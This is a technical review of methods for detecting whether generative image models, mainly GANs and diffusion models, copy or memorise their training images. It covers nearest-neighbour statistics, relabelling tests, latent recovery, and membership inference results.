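They checked the statistic on a model whose copying they could control. It places a small blur around each training point and samples from the result, so a narrower blur means closer copies. On two-dimensional data, $C_T$ was near zero at the best-fitting width and fell sharply below it. The Fréchet distance between the training and generated points, which is FID without the image features, was effectively the same for every narrower width. Xu and colleagues' FID gap had detected copies because it used a held-out set, which this version of the distance does not. A kernel MMD test that did use held-out points also failed to distinguish the copying models from the best-fitting one. On MNIST digits, the nearest-neighbour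 classifier gave the models that copied most closely the scores nearest to ideal, because the comparison included only 10,000 of the 50,000 training digits and so missed most of the originals.

Meehan and colleagues also tested BigGAN on three ImageNet classes: coffee, soap bubble and schooner. They used 1,300 training photographs and 2,000 generated images per class, and measured distances in Inception features reduced to 64 dimensions. $C_T$ stayed well below zero unless they let the latent vectors range almost freely. They concluded that BigGAN puts too much probability near its training photographs. But each class has only 50 held-out photographs, so they could use only three cells. Two of the cells they present as copied had $Z_U$ values of −1.46 and −1.00, and chance would produce values that low about 7% and 16% of the time.

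### Copies that cancel out

Averaging over cells does not fully solve the problem of uneven generators. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how badly it can fail. Suppose a generator copies 40% of the time and otherwise produces poor samples that lie farther from the training set than held-out points do in 83% of comparisons. Then $\Delta$ is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.83, or about ½, the value for a perfect model.

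The experiment used 2,000 training points in the shape of two half-moons. The artificial generator produced some of its samples by copying 20 of those points with slight noise, and drew the rest from a blurred version of the data. Without cells, the 2020 test detected no copying even when 40% of the samples were copies. With 5 or 10 cells it detected copying only at 40%, and with 20 cells at 30% and above.

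Their alternative defines copying one training point at a time. A generated image $x'$ is a *(λ, γ)-copy* of a training image $x$ if some ball $B$ centred on $x$ contains $x'$ and satisfies

$$q(B) \ge \lambda\, p(B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(B) \le \gamma$$

where $p(B)$ and $q(B)$ are the probabilities that the true distribution and the generator assign to the ball. In words, the generator visits a small neighbourhood of that training image at least λ times as often as the source does. The share of generated images that are copies is the *copy rate*. It is 1 for the memoriser and 0 for a perfect generator, and poor samples elsewhere cannot hide it. With λ = 20 and γ = 0.00025, their detector found significant copying in the half-moons experiment at every share from 10% up, and none when the generator was perfect.

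The method uses only the training set and generated samples, not a held-out set, but it has to estimate the true probability of balls so small that they may contain only one training image. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extrapolate from larger balls, assuming that probability shrinks with the radius as a power law. They also proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. For any detector and any number κ, there is a distribution on which the detector needs at least κ training examples, even if it only has to be right to within a third, two times out of three. The less smooth the distribution, the more data a detector needs, and nobody knows how smooth the distribution of natural photographs is at such small scales.

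A simpler statistic avoids the cancellation without estimating any densities. In *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, Platzer and Reutterer (2021) randomly split tables of records into equal training and held-out halves, then computed the share of synthetic records whose nearest real record was in the training half. Without copying, the share should be about 50%. Since the generator never processes the held-out half, its samples cannot be biased towards that half, and bad samples are equally likely to be nearest to either one. The generator with 40% copies would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. The statistic can miss rare copying, because 2% copies would raise the share only to 51%, and with 500 samples chance alone moves it by about two points.

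### A test that accuses the innocent

The opposite error, a false finding of copying, is more serious for $Z_U$. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023) describes a check that replaces the training set with test images, which a model cannot have memorised, and recomputes $C_T$. The scores barely changed for 13 models of CIFAR-10, including GANs, so something other than memorisation was driving them.

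In a two-dimensional example from the same work, a model that produced only the centres of the data's five clusters got a $C_T$ of −16.14, while a model that replayed the training set got −25.26. This suggests the cause, since cluster centres are close to many training points without being copies of them.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, isolated this effect with a model that has no access to the training set. The data are 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions. The model draws 500 points from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. In the last row of the table, a fifth of the samples are instead slightly noisy copies of training points. On average, a held-out point lies 2.14 from its nearest training point.

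| Model | Average distance from a generated point to its nearest training point | $Z_U$ | Relabelling test, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower than the data ($s$ = 0.7) | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Same spread as the data ($s$ = 1.0) | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Wider than the data ($s$ = 1.3) | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Same spread, but one sample in five is a copy | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

Judged by $Z_U$, the model with $s$ = 0.7 looks far more like a copier than the model that actually copies. Its samples crowd towards the centre, where they are closer to every real point, including the held-out ones. More data makes this worse. Majhi and Bagchi prove that whenever $\Delta$ is below ½, whatever the reason, $Z_U$ tends to minus infinity as the generated and held-out sets grow. In this example, making both sets ten times larger would take $Z_U$ from −9.8 to about −31.

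$Z_U$ is still a valid test of whether generated images lie as far from the training set as held-out images do, but a rejection does not by itself show copying. The same problem casts doubt on the BigGAN result. Restricting the latent vectors concentrates the output on typical images, much as lowering $s$ does, so we would expect a negative $C_T$ under heavy restriction even if BigGAN copied nothing.

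### Relabelling the real images

The last column of the table comes from what Majhi and Bagchi call the *swap test*. It works as follows.

1. Generate a set of images and keep it fixed.
2. Take equal numbers of training and held-out images, and compute a statistic that is larger when the generated images resemble the training images more. The share of samples whose nearest real image is a training one will do, and is what the table uses.
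3. Pool the real images, label a random half of them "training" and the rest "held-out", and recompute the statistic. Repeat this $B$ times, for instance 199.
4. Count the relabellings whose statistic is at least as large as the original one. The $p$-value is that count plus one, divided by $B + 1$.

The test is exact if the training and held-out images are a random split of one collection and the generator does not depend on which of those images it was trained on. Once the generated images are fixed, every way of labelling the real ones is then equally likely. The true labelling is one more random draw alongside the 199 others, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the 200. A $p$-value of 0.05 or less therefore occurs at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic and doesn't require a normal approximation, a minimum sample size or a good generator.

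With three training and three held-out images, for example, there are 20 labellings. If every generated image is next to a training image, and each training image has at least one generated image next to it, only the true labelling gives a perfect score, so the $p$-value over all labellings is 1/20. For the crowded model with $s$ = 0.7, the samples are as close to the held-out points as to the training points, so swapping labels changes the score little.

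The same symmetry explains a fix in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment*, which swaps the training and generated images in $C_T$. The modified score compares the distances from training images and from held-out images to their nearest generated images. In the two-dimensional example, it gave −0.86 for the cluster centres and −16.71 for the memoriser. On models trained on CIFAR-10, however, it still didn't track the measured share of copies well, and the paper recommends searching for copies directly.

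### Twenty-nine generators, four of which copy

An exact test controls false alarms only for its own null hypothesis, that the generator does not depend on its particular training images. A generator can depend on them without copying any. To find out how often that happens, Majhi and Bagchi trained 16 small diffusion models and 13 GANs and variational autoencoders on some or all of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each. They counted a sample as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

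Four diffusion models, trained on 100 to 500 images, copied training images in at least a fifth of their samples. Another 24 models copied almost nothing, making at most six copies each. The researchers set aside one borderline diffusion model, which made 24 copies.

They compared several statistics. The *near-duplicate count* is the number of samples within that same quarter-spacing of a training image, minus the number within that distance of a held-out image. To compute the *small-scale mass*, the statistic they recommend, they placed a ball around every generated and every training image and counted the separate regions where the two kinds of ball overlap. At a small radius, this count is roughly one per copied training image. They added up the counts over all radii below the near-duplicate limit and subtracted the same total computed with held-out images in place of training images.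 An all-scale version also includes larger radii.

Every statistic detected all four copiers. The table gives the rejections at the 5% level among the 24 models that did not copy. The held-out images were either the official CIFAR-10 test set or, where possible, a random sample of unused training images.

| Statistic | Reference | Rejections, random split | Rejections, test set | What a rejection means |
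|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_U$ | Normal curve | 10 | 12 | Samples lie nearer the training set than held-out images do, for any reason |
| Nearest-neighbour share | Relabelling | 7 | 7 | The model depends on its particular training images |
| $Z_U$ | Relabelling | 5 | 5 | The same |
| $C_T$ | Relabelling | 4 | 6 | The same |
| All-scale mass | Relabelling | 2 | 4 | The same |
| Small-scale mass | Relabelling | 1 | 0 | Samples sit almost on top of training images |
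| Near-duplicate count | Relabelling | 0 | 0 | The same |

Chance should produce about 1.2 rejections in 24 exact tests. The nearest-neighbour share gave seven, so most of its rejections probably reflect real dependence on the training set. They are relevant to overfitting, but interpreting them as copying would be wrong in all seven cases. The count and the nearest-neighbour share disagreed on seven models, always in the same direction, which has a probability of 1.6% if neither is more likely to reject.

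The count's perfect record is partly due to the set-up, because the count and the definition of a copy use the same distance threshold. An independent judge, such as a person comparing pairs of images, might have found copies that both missed. The results also depend on where the threshold is set. With a tighter cutoff of 0.15 of the spacing, the count missed one of the four models that copied, and with a looser cutoff of 0.5 it rejected models that did not copy. Over that range, two of six borderline models changed classification under the small-scale mass, and three did under the count.

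Restricting the test to near-duplicates also makes it more sensitive to rare copying. Majhi and Bagchi took a diffusion model that copied nothing and replaced some of its 500 samples with slightly noisy copies of training images. With 10 copies (2%), tests based on the count and the small-scale mass rejected the null hypothesis in all five repeats at both noise levels. Tests based on the nearest-neighbour share and $Z_U$ needed about 50 copies (10%) to reject it. This fits the arithmetic above, because 10% copies would raise the share to 55%, just over two standard errors from one half.

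### The small GANs

Seven of the 29 models were GANs, each with a generator of about 1.2 million weights. Majhi and Bagchi found no copies among the 500 samples from each GAN. The $p$-values below come from relabelling with the official test set as the held-out source.

| Training images | Nearest-neighbour share, $p$ | $Z_U$, $p$ | Small-scale mass, $p$ | Copies in 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
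| 50 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 0.390 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.064 | 0.123 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 200, another random start | 0.501 | 0.052 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.163 | 0.263 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.110 | 0.428 | 0.49 | 0 |

Samples from the GAN trained on 50 images lay nearer a training image than a held-out image 83.6% of the time. If the 500 samples were independent coin tosses, that share would be 15 standard errors from one half, and the $p$-value would be far smaller than the 0.011 that relabelling gives. Relabelling probably gives a larger value because it accounts for many samples gathering around the same few real images, whose labels then largely decide the share.

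So this GAN had overfitted to its 50 images without closely reproducing any of them. Xu and colleagues' results agree with this. They saw a gap only when they trained on 10 faces, and they remark that even 50 images are difficult for GANs to memorise.

Majhi and Bagchi attribute the contrast with diffusion models to the training objectives. The best diffusion model for a finite training set is that set blurred by noise, whereas an adversarial objective only requires two distributions to match. This explanation seems incomplete, because under the original GAN objective, a generator trained on a finite set is also optimal only when it reproduces that set. The difference may instead come from how close each kind of training gets to its optimum.

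Even for GANs this small, the result is limited. Finding no copies in 500 samples is compatible with a copy rate of up to about 0.6%, and a test based on pixel distance would miss a copy that was slightly shifted or recoloured. Whether full-scale GANs copy is a separate question, which researchers have also studied by searching for latent vectors that reproduce training images.

### The choice of distance

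All of these tests depend on a distance between images, and their results can reverse depending on which distance is used. Xu and colleagues shifted real photographs by up to 4 pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees. In pixel space, every distance-based measure scored the altered photographs as if they came from a different distribution. In the features of a classifier trained on ImageNet, the scores hardly changed.

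Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a starker case in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 rendered pictures of objects, then computed $Z_U$ for the same model and training set with two sets of features. With DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, $Z_U$ was +8.58, which would mean no copying. With SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, it was −8.71.

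Pu and colleagues also warn that poor samples far from all real data can push $Z_U$ above zero, so they compare only models with similar Fréchet distances to held-out data. This helps avoid mistaking poor quality for originality, but without relabelling, concentration alone can still make $Z_U$ negative.

Tests restricted to near-duplicates work poorly in the feature space of SSCD, a copy-detection model, because nearly all distances there are alike and a near-duplicate scale has little meaning. In Majhi and Bagchi's data, the first-percentile distance was only 4% larger than the smallest in SSCD space, but 3.6 times as large in pixel space. They tested Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image diffusion model, with 1,826 prompts known to produce memorised images. In SSCD space the small-scale mass gave no evidence of copying ($p$ = 0.89), while the nearest-neighbour share was 72.8% ($p$ =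 0.0005). In pixel space the small-scale mass was significant, but only 39 of the generated images were close pixel copies, of 5 originals. Most of the memorisation consisted of reproduced layouts.

Distance-based tests miss some kinds of memorisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a generator that applies a colour filter to its training images, which their definition would not count as copying. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) describes a kind of memorisation in variational autoencoders and similar models that the usual nearest-neighbour tests do not capture.

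### From a whole model to single images

A rejection by the swap test applies to the model as a whole and doesn't identify the images it copied. Majhi and Bagchi tried to identify individual copied images, using 61 that Stable Diffusion is known to have memorised. For each one, they generated pictures from its prompts and took the median SSCD similarity to the original.

A fair test for copying compares the similarity between the generated pictures and the original with the same measure for control captions and their own originals. Ranking the original among random images instead produced 596 false discoveries on 2,365 control images that the model had not memorised, because a caption describes its own image and so the generated picture resembles that image more than a random one. With 300 control captions, the fair test identified 36 of the 61 images at a false-discovery rate of 5%. Using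 the highest similarity instead of the median raised the number to about 46, because the median misses images that the model copies only occasionally.

The choice of procedure changes how well remedies appear to work. The benchmark that supplied the prompts counts an image as memorised if its similarity to any generated picture is above 0.5. Adding random words to the prompt cut the number of memorised images from 39 to 22 by that rule, and from 36 to 11 by the calibrated median. The audit needs a prompt tied to each image, so it does not carry over directly to a GAN without text input.

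### What to run

The most important step is to set aside a random part of the image collection before training. Without a random split, the swap test is exact only if the held-out images match the training images in every relevant way. Stable Diffusion has no such split, and relabelled $Z_U$ rejected the null hypothesis there even for prompts unconnected to any memorised image, which suggests that the control images did not quite match the training images. The borderline CIFAR-10 diffusion model had a $p$-value of 0.055 against the official test set and 0.02 against a random split.

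The near-duplicate count with relabelling is the best default test for copying. It matched or beat the small-scale mass on false alarms and is much easier to compute. The cutoff has to be fixed in advance, and the test is worth repeating at one or two others. The nearest-neighbour share, relabelled in the same way, is useful alongside it for detecting dependence on the training set. If the share test rejects and the count test doesn't, the generator has probably overfitted without producing close copies. There is little reason to compare $Z_U$ or $C_T$ with a normal curve.

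When a generator copies only the layout of training images, detecting the copies requires computing the nearest-neighbour share in copy-detection features and then inspecting the closest pairs. Other measures score each sample's authenticity separately or add a memorisation penalty to FID.

The comparison needs enough training images and enough generated samples. If it includes only a fifth of the training images, it will miss about four copies in five. A generator that copies once in a thousand images must produce about 10,000 samples to yield the ten copies that the count reliably detected.

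## Do trained GAN generators copy their training images?

In theory, a GAN trained on a finite set should end up reproducing it, because a strong enough discriminator can exploit any difference between the generator's output and the training images until none is left. Yet most generators that researchers have checked don't seem to copy, and Brock and colleagues found no copies when they looked up the nearest neighbours of BigGAN's samples. This may be because training stops far short of its optimum or because the checks are too weak to detect copying, and there is some evidence for each.

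### How much training the optimum would take

*Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Yang and E (2021) that GAN training eventually either diverges or converges to the training set. Yang and E also proved that stopping early can produce a good generator before that happens. When training must stop depends on how quickly copying sets in, and *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs* (Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow, 2018) gives a reason to expect it to be slow.

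Training uses only a finite number of latent vectors. Suppose it succeeds completely on $L$ of them, so that the generator maps each one to one of the $m$ training images, with an equal number of vectors per image. New samples are generated from fresh latent vectors, for which the generator may output something else. Copying is therefore itself a learning problem, because the generator has to generalise from the latent vectors it trained on to all the others.

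The usual way to guarantee such generalisation is to show that, for every generator training could produce, the copy rate on the $L$ vectors is close to the copy rate on fresh ones. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a limit on any such guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of latent vectors,

$$\sup_{G}\,\Big|\Pr_{z}\big[G(z)\text{ is a copy}\big]-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\big[G(z_i)\text{ is a copy}\big]\Big| \;\ge\; c_1\frac{m}{L}-c_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{L}}$$

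where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The proof uses the fact that a family of generators rich enough to store any $m$ images can also store $m$ slightly different ones. For each training image, the family contains generators that output it exactly and generators that output a displaced version, too far away to count as a copy. That amounts to $m$ independent switches, and a family with that much freedom can fit the $L$ training vectors without being tied down elsewhere. A tight guarantee therefore needs $L$ to be much larger than $m$.

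The theorem assumes that each latent vector still maps to the same image as before when the training images shift slightly. It also assumes that images can be described by numbers spread evenly over a cube, and it defines copies as images that nearly coincide in that description. The larger caveat is that the theorem concerns the worst generator in the family, whereas training picks one. A generator may still copy even when copying isn't guaranteed.

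They also argue that producing realistic new images is easier to learn. About $1/\varepsilon^2$ latent vectors should be enough to guarantee realistic output on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the latent space, whatever the size of the training set. The standard for "realistic" is weak, since an image qualifies if its description is not too far from the origin. They expect, but do not prove, that this task needs a smaller family of generators.

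Nagarajan and colleagues used a toy experiment to estimate how many latent vectors a GAN must be trained on to memorise its data. They fixed a set of latent vectors, trained a GAN on seven data points until it reproduced the points at all those vectors, and then tried new ones. With few fixed vectors, the new outputs formed a single blob covering all seven points. With more, they formed a ring. It took about 50,000 fixed vectors for the outputs to land on the seven points alone. The researchers put this at roughly 5,000 vectors per data point (the division gives closer to 7,000) and estimated that memorising 50,000 images would take on the order of $10^8$ vectors.

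BigGAN's generator processed about 338 million latent vectors before its ImageNet run collapsed, or about 260 per training image. At the rate seen in the toy experiments, it would have needed 6.4 billion to copy the training set, about 19 times as many. Extrapolating from seven toy data points to ImageNet is very speculative, but it suggests that training of large GANs stops or collapses long before they could copy their training sets wholesale.

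But the rate cannot be the whole explanation. When Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on 1,000 faces, the generator processed roughly 25,000 latent vectors per face, if it took as many as the discriminator took real images. Yet its FID was nearly five times worse than that of a generator replaying those faces. Despite that much training, it did not reach the optimum, presumably because the overfitted discriminator had stopped giving it useful gradients.

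### Searching the generator for a given image

Papers on new GANs often print a few generated images beside the closest training images. Differences between them are meant to show that the generator doesn't copy. But in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) mirrored a face and searched for its nearest neighbour by pixel distance, and the search no longer returned the original. A generator that mirrored its training images would therefore pass the check. A few images are also too small a sample. If one sample in a hundred is a copy, ten random samples contain no copy about 90% of the time.

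Their alternative, *latent recovery*, runs the search the other way. It takes a real image $y$ and looks for the latent vector whose output is closest to it:

$$z^*(y)=\arg\min_{z}\lVert G(z)-y\rVert_2^2$$

The search starts from a random latent vector and improves it with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that needed about 50 steps where plain gradient descent takes about 500. The error that remains measures how well the generator can reproduce $y$. A generator that has memorised its training images should reproduce them better than validation images, so Webster and colleagues compared the median errors on the two sets:

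$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{median error on validation images}-\text{median error on training images}}{\text{median error on validation images}}$$

They also computed a $p$-value for whether the two sets of errors could come from the same distribution, and counted a value below 1% as overfitting. The main results are on faces from the CelebA-HQ collection:

| Model | Training images | Median error, training | Median error, validation | Gap | $p$ |
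|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| GAN with a gradient penalty | 26,000 | 0.0340 | 0.0343 | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder with a GAN loss | 128 | 0.0154 | 0.157 | 90% | below 0.001 |
| Autoencoder with a GAN loss | 8,192 | 0.0742 | 0.0884 | 16% | below 0.001 |
| Autoencoder with a GAN loss | 26,000 | 0.0996 | 0.101 | 1.9% | 0.13 |
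| CycleGAN | 4,096 | 0.0064 | 0.0087 | 26% | below 0.001 |
| GLO (no discriminator) | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 17.5% | below 0.001 |
| GLO (no discriminator) | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 3.7% | 0.21 |

The first three are pure GANs, whose generators learn only from a discriminator. The autoencoder and CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one kind to another, are trained with both a discriminator and a loss for failing to reconstruct the input image. For these two, the errors are the models' own reconstruction errors. GLO assigns each training image a fixed latent vector and trains the generator to output the image from that vector.

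Webster and colleagues concluded that overfitting is undetectable in pure GANs and detectable in hybrid models. Their conclusion about hybrid models is sound, and the type of loss could plausibly explain the difference, because a reconstruction loss ties a particular input to a particular training image and a pure GAN loss doesn't. But their table doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the number of training images. They trained every pure GAN on 26,000 faces, and at that size the autoencoder and GLO show no detectable gap either. The large gaps all come from smaller training sets, on which they could not train a good pure GAN.

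The search was also less sensitive for some generators than for others. One way to check is to run it on a generator's own images, which it should recover almost exactly. For DCGAN, the median error was 0.0037 on generated images and about 0.05 on real ones, so a memorised face would have stood out. For the progressive GAN, the figures were 0.018 and 0.033, so a memorised face would have been harder to detect. The search could not recover any images generated by the progressive GAN trained on bedrooms, so that model was left out of the analysis.

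The test could also miss rare copying. Memorising 1% of the training faces would barely change the median error. With 2,000 images in each sample, the $p$-value would fall below 1% only if the two cumulative error curves were about five percentage points apart somewhere. The result is therefore good evidence that these GANs had not memorised their training faces as a whole, but poor evidence that they had memorised none.

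Other checks support the same conclusion. Searching for only the eyes of each face gave a $p$-value of 0.05, and searching for only the mouth gave 0.69. When Webster and colleagues used the progressive GAN to sharpen heavily blurred photographs, it changed the person's identity even in photographs it had trained on. They also noticed that a GAN trained on pictures of towers produced recognisable Eiffel Towers. Their method does not measure whether a generator has learned a specific object, which can happen without storing a specific photograph of it.

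### Taking the randomness out of training

A pure GAN can memorise its training images under the right conditions, as Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*. They suspected that the randomness in ordinary training prevents copying. This randomness comes from drawing fresh latent vectors at every step and from using small random batches of images. To remove both sources, they trained on 12,800 images of 32 by 32 pixels with a fixed set of 12,800 latent vectors and very large batches. They then compared 200 generated images with their nearest training images. The table gives the average difference per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

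| Batch size | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | Faces (FFHQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1.55 | 4.90 | 6.39 |
| 800 | 3.05 | 8.04 | 10.70 |
| 200 | 7.43 | 24.47 | 27.81 |
| 50 | 9.06 | 28.31 | 32.84 |
| 3,200, with noise added to the latent vectors | 6.09 | 34.39 | 35.56 |

At a batch size of 3,200, the generated images were nearly indistinguishable from training images. The generator also covered almost the whole training set, since the average CIFAR-10 training image was a distance of only 4.88 from its nearest generated image. So neither the adversarial loss nor this kind of network prevents copying.

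However, Yazici and colleagues looked only at latent vectors used in training, so their result is the starting point of Nagarajan and colleagues' argument, not a counterexample to it. Each training image had a single latent vector, whereas the toy experiment needed thousands per data point before fresh vectors produced copies.

The experiment in the last row of the table comes closer to ordinary training. They added fresh random noise to each fixed latent vector at every step, so the generator had to output the same image for a whole cloud of nearby vectors. On CIFAR-10 the difference rose sevenfold, even when measured at the centre of each cloud. Copying was still possible in principle, because two random latent vectors of this size are typically 32 apart and the noise moved each one by about 16, so the clouds were distinct. But the generator did not learn to output the same image throughout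 each cloud.

Yazici and colleagues found more copying with larger batches, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues found less in some preliminary runs. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups measured copying at different latent vectors. Large batches probably help a generator match its training images exactly at the latent vectors it trained on, while small batches may help it copy them at new latent vectors too.

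### Copying and the size of the training set

Neither experiment shows whether a GAN copies when it is trained and sampled in the normal way. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *When do GANs replicate?* They trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2, using the models' original training procedures, on random subsets of three collections: 200 to 8,000 celebrity faces, 1,000 to 8,189 flowers and 200 to 30,000 bedrooms, all at 128 by 128 pixels. They drew 1,024 samples from each generator and counted how many lay within a fixed pixel distance of a training image.

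They chose pixel distance because it is strict. Any image it flags closely matches a training image, which makes it useful for proving that a GAN copies. It misses many copies, such as training images that the generator has shifted or recoloured, so it is a poor tool for proving that a GAN doesn't copy.

GANs trained on small datasets produced copies of their training images, often nearly exact ones, and those trained on larger datasets produced fewer. *When does GAN replicate?* (2021) reports in its supplement that, with 1,000 flower images, 89.75% of BigGAN's samples and 63.08% of StyleGAN2's were copies, using a somewhat looser distance limit for counting a copy than in the main experiments. Because these are ordinary samples from fresh latent vectors, they are the clearest evidence that a full-sized GAN architecture can copy.

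Feng and colleagues then fitted a formula. They measured the complexity of each subset by its *intrinsic dimension* $\mu$, an estimate of how many independent ways its images vary, based on the distances between neighbouring images. For 1,000 images it was about 17 for faces, 21 for bedrooms and 22 for flowers. The share of copies followed

$$P = a^{\,b\mu - c}$$

with $a$ between 0.96 and 0.98 and $c$ close to 100 in all six combinations of GAN and collection, so that only $b$ differed much. The fit was good, with $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.999. They presumably rescaled $\mu$ first, because its raw values would give almost no copies at any size.

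To get from complexity to the number of images $n$, they used a second fit, $n = s\,e^{\beta\mu}$, where $s$ and $\beta$ are constants for each collection. They describe the resulting decline in copying as exponential in dataset size as well. But putting one formula into the other gives

$$P = a^{-c}\Big(\frac{n}{s}\Big)^{-k}, \qquad k=\frac{b}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{a}$$

which is a power law. Doubling the dataset divides the share of copies by the same factor each time, so the share gets small but never reaches zero. A true exponential would fall much faster. If the fit held for a million images, a large GAN would still copy now and then, though nobody should lean on a curve fitted to a few thousand images that far out.

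The formula can be used to predict copying from one small subset, before the full dataset exists. Its median error was 2.4 percentage points when predicting the share of copies from complexity. When predicting the number of images needed to reach a target share, its median error was about 1,600 images, but its error for BigGAN on bedrooms was almost 15 million. Such a large error is to be expected when the curve has a long, flat tail.

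The main weakness of the design is that Feng and colleagues did not test held-out images to see how many would fall within the same distance of the training set. This probably matters little for flowers, because two different photographs of flowers are rarely that close. It does matter for MNIST, where they found that both GANs copied even when trained on the full set of handwritten digits. That set has an intrinsic dimension of only 12.7, about the same as a set of 200 faces, and a new handwritten "1" may well lie that close to some "1" in the training set.

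Small datasets don't always lead to copying. In experiments on artificial data with 1,024 dimensions, *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) found that the samples moved further from the training set as it shrank. The small GANs that Majhi and Bagchi trained made no copies either, even from 50 images. A small training set makes copying possible, but the generator also needs enough capacity and stable training. Feng and colleagues saw signs of this when they paid online workers to rate generated images. They expected quality to be high where GANs copied, then to drop, then to recover as the data grew. Only three of the six combinations followed the full pattern, and StyleGAN2 did not produce good images from its smallest sets of faces and flowers.

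### Guessing which images were in the training set

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to determine whether a given image was in a model's training set. It is more sensitive than a search for copies, because a generator can reveal something about its training images without reproducing any of them. The attack's *true-positive rate* is the share of training images that it identifies, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of other images that it wrongly labels as training images. Random guessing gives equal rates.

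Attacks that use the discriminator to identify training images work well. Shateri and colleagues trained three GANs on a tenth of MNIST, with the same generator design and different discriminators. The attacker, who knew the size of the training set, ranked all the digits by discriminator score and marked the top tenth as training images. Random guessing would get 10% of these right.

| Discriminator | Correct among those marked | Implied false-positive rate | Memorisation ratio of the generator |
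|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 60% | 4.4% | 1.18 |
| Strong | 54% | 5.1% | 0.98 |
| Mild | 32% | 7.6% | 0.96 |

A memorisation ratio above 1 means that generated digits lie closer to the training set than held-out digits do, and only the generator with the most overfitted discriminator had a ratio above 1. This hints that a heavily memorising discriminator can pull its generator towards the training images, which would count against the view that discriminator memorisation is harmless. The evidence is weak because there were only three runs and the ratio also rises for other reasons.

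People who share a GAN usually share only the generator. Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023), in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*, attacked generators using only their samples. Their main attack trains a new network, much like an independent critic, to tell generated images from fresh real ones, then applies it to the image being tested. If the network classifies that image as generated, the attack treats this as a sign that the image was in the training set.

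This seems backwards, since the image is real either way. Olagoke and colleagues justify it with a simplified model in which a generator copies a training image with probability $1-\beta$ and otherwise produces a new image from the true distribution. Let $p$ be the true distribution, $t$ the distribution of training images and $q$ the generator's. Then

$$q(x)=\beta\,p(x)+(1-\beta)\,t(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\beta+(1-\beta)\,\frac{t(x)}{p(x)}$$

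The left-hand ratio distinguishes generated images from fresh ones, and the right-hand ratio does the same for training images. The two ratios rise together, so the best detector of generated images is also the best detector of training images. Real generators are not such simple mixtures, and Olagoke and colleagues use the result to explain why the attack can work at all.

The attacks targeted four GANs trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. For each GAN, the table shows the best result from the seven listed attacks and the average of all seven.

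| GAN | Best true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Average at 1% | Average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 2.2% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| DCGAN | 1.7% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Projection GAN | 2.0% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| ContraGAN | 1.7% | 1.0% | 10.3% |

Olagoke and colleagues emphasise that some attacks find two to six times as many training images as chance at low false-positive rates. But the averages are almost exactly at chance, and the best figure was chosen from 28. The test was also small, because training and attack together used 59,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, leaving 1,000 that neither used. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore means wrongly identifying ten images as training images. BigGAN's true-positive rate of 2.2% is about 22 correct guesses, probably out of 1,000, where chance gives ten.

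One of the attacks compares an image's distance to the generated samples with its distance to a set of reference photographs. Its results were almost identical on all four GANs, with a true-positive rate of 0.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or six times chance, on each. Four different generators are unlikely to leak the same amount, so the attack's success probably came from the reference photographs. The evidence for leakage through the generator on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak.

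The results were stronger on genetic data. Against a GAN trained on 3,000 people's records with 805 genetic positions each, one attack identified 7.8% of the training records at a 1% false positive rate and 28.9% at a 10% rate. Another identified 6.4% at a 1% rate against a GAN trained on 6,500 records with 5,000 positions each. The researchers also generated more than a million synthetic records and found no exact copy of a training record. A successful attack therefore shows that a generator leaks information about its training data, but not that it copies training records.

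### GANs and diffusion models

Olagoke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, which found that diffusion models memorise up to five times more of their training data than GANs. They add that attacks on diffusion models succeed more often than their own attacks on GANs, but leave open whether GANs are more private or whether better attacks on them have yet to be developed.

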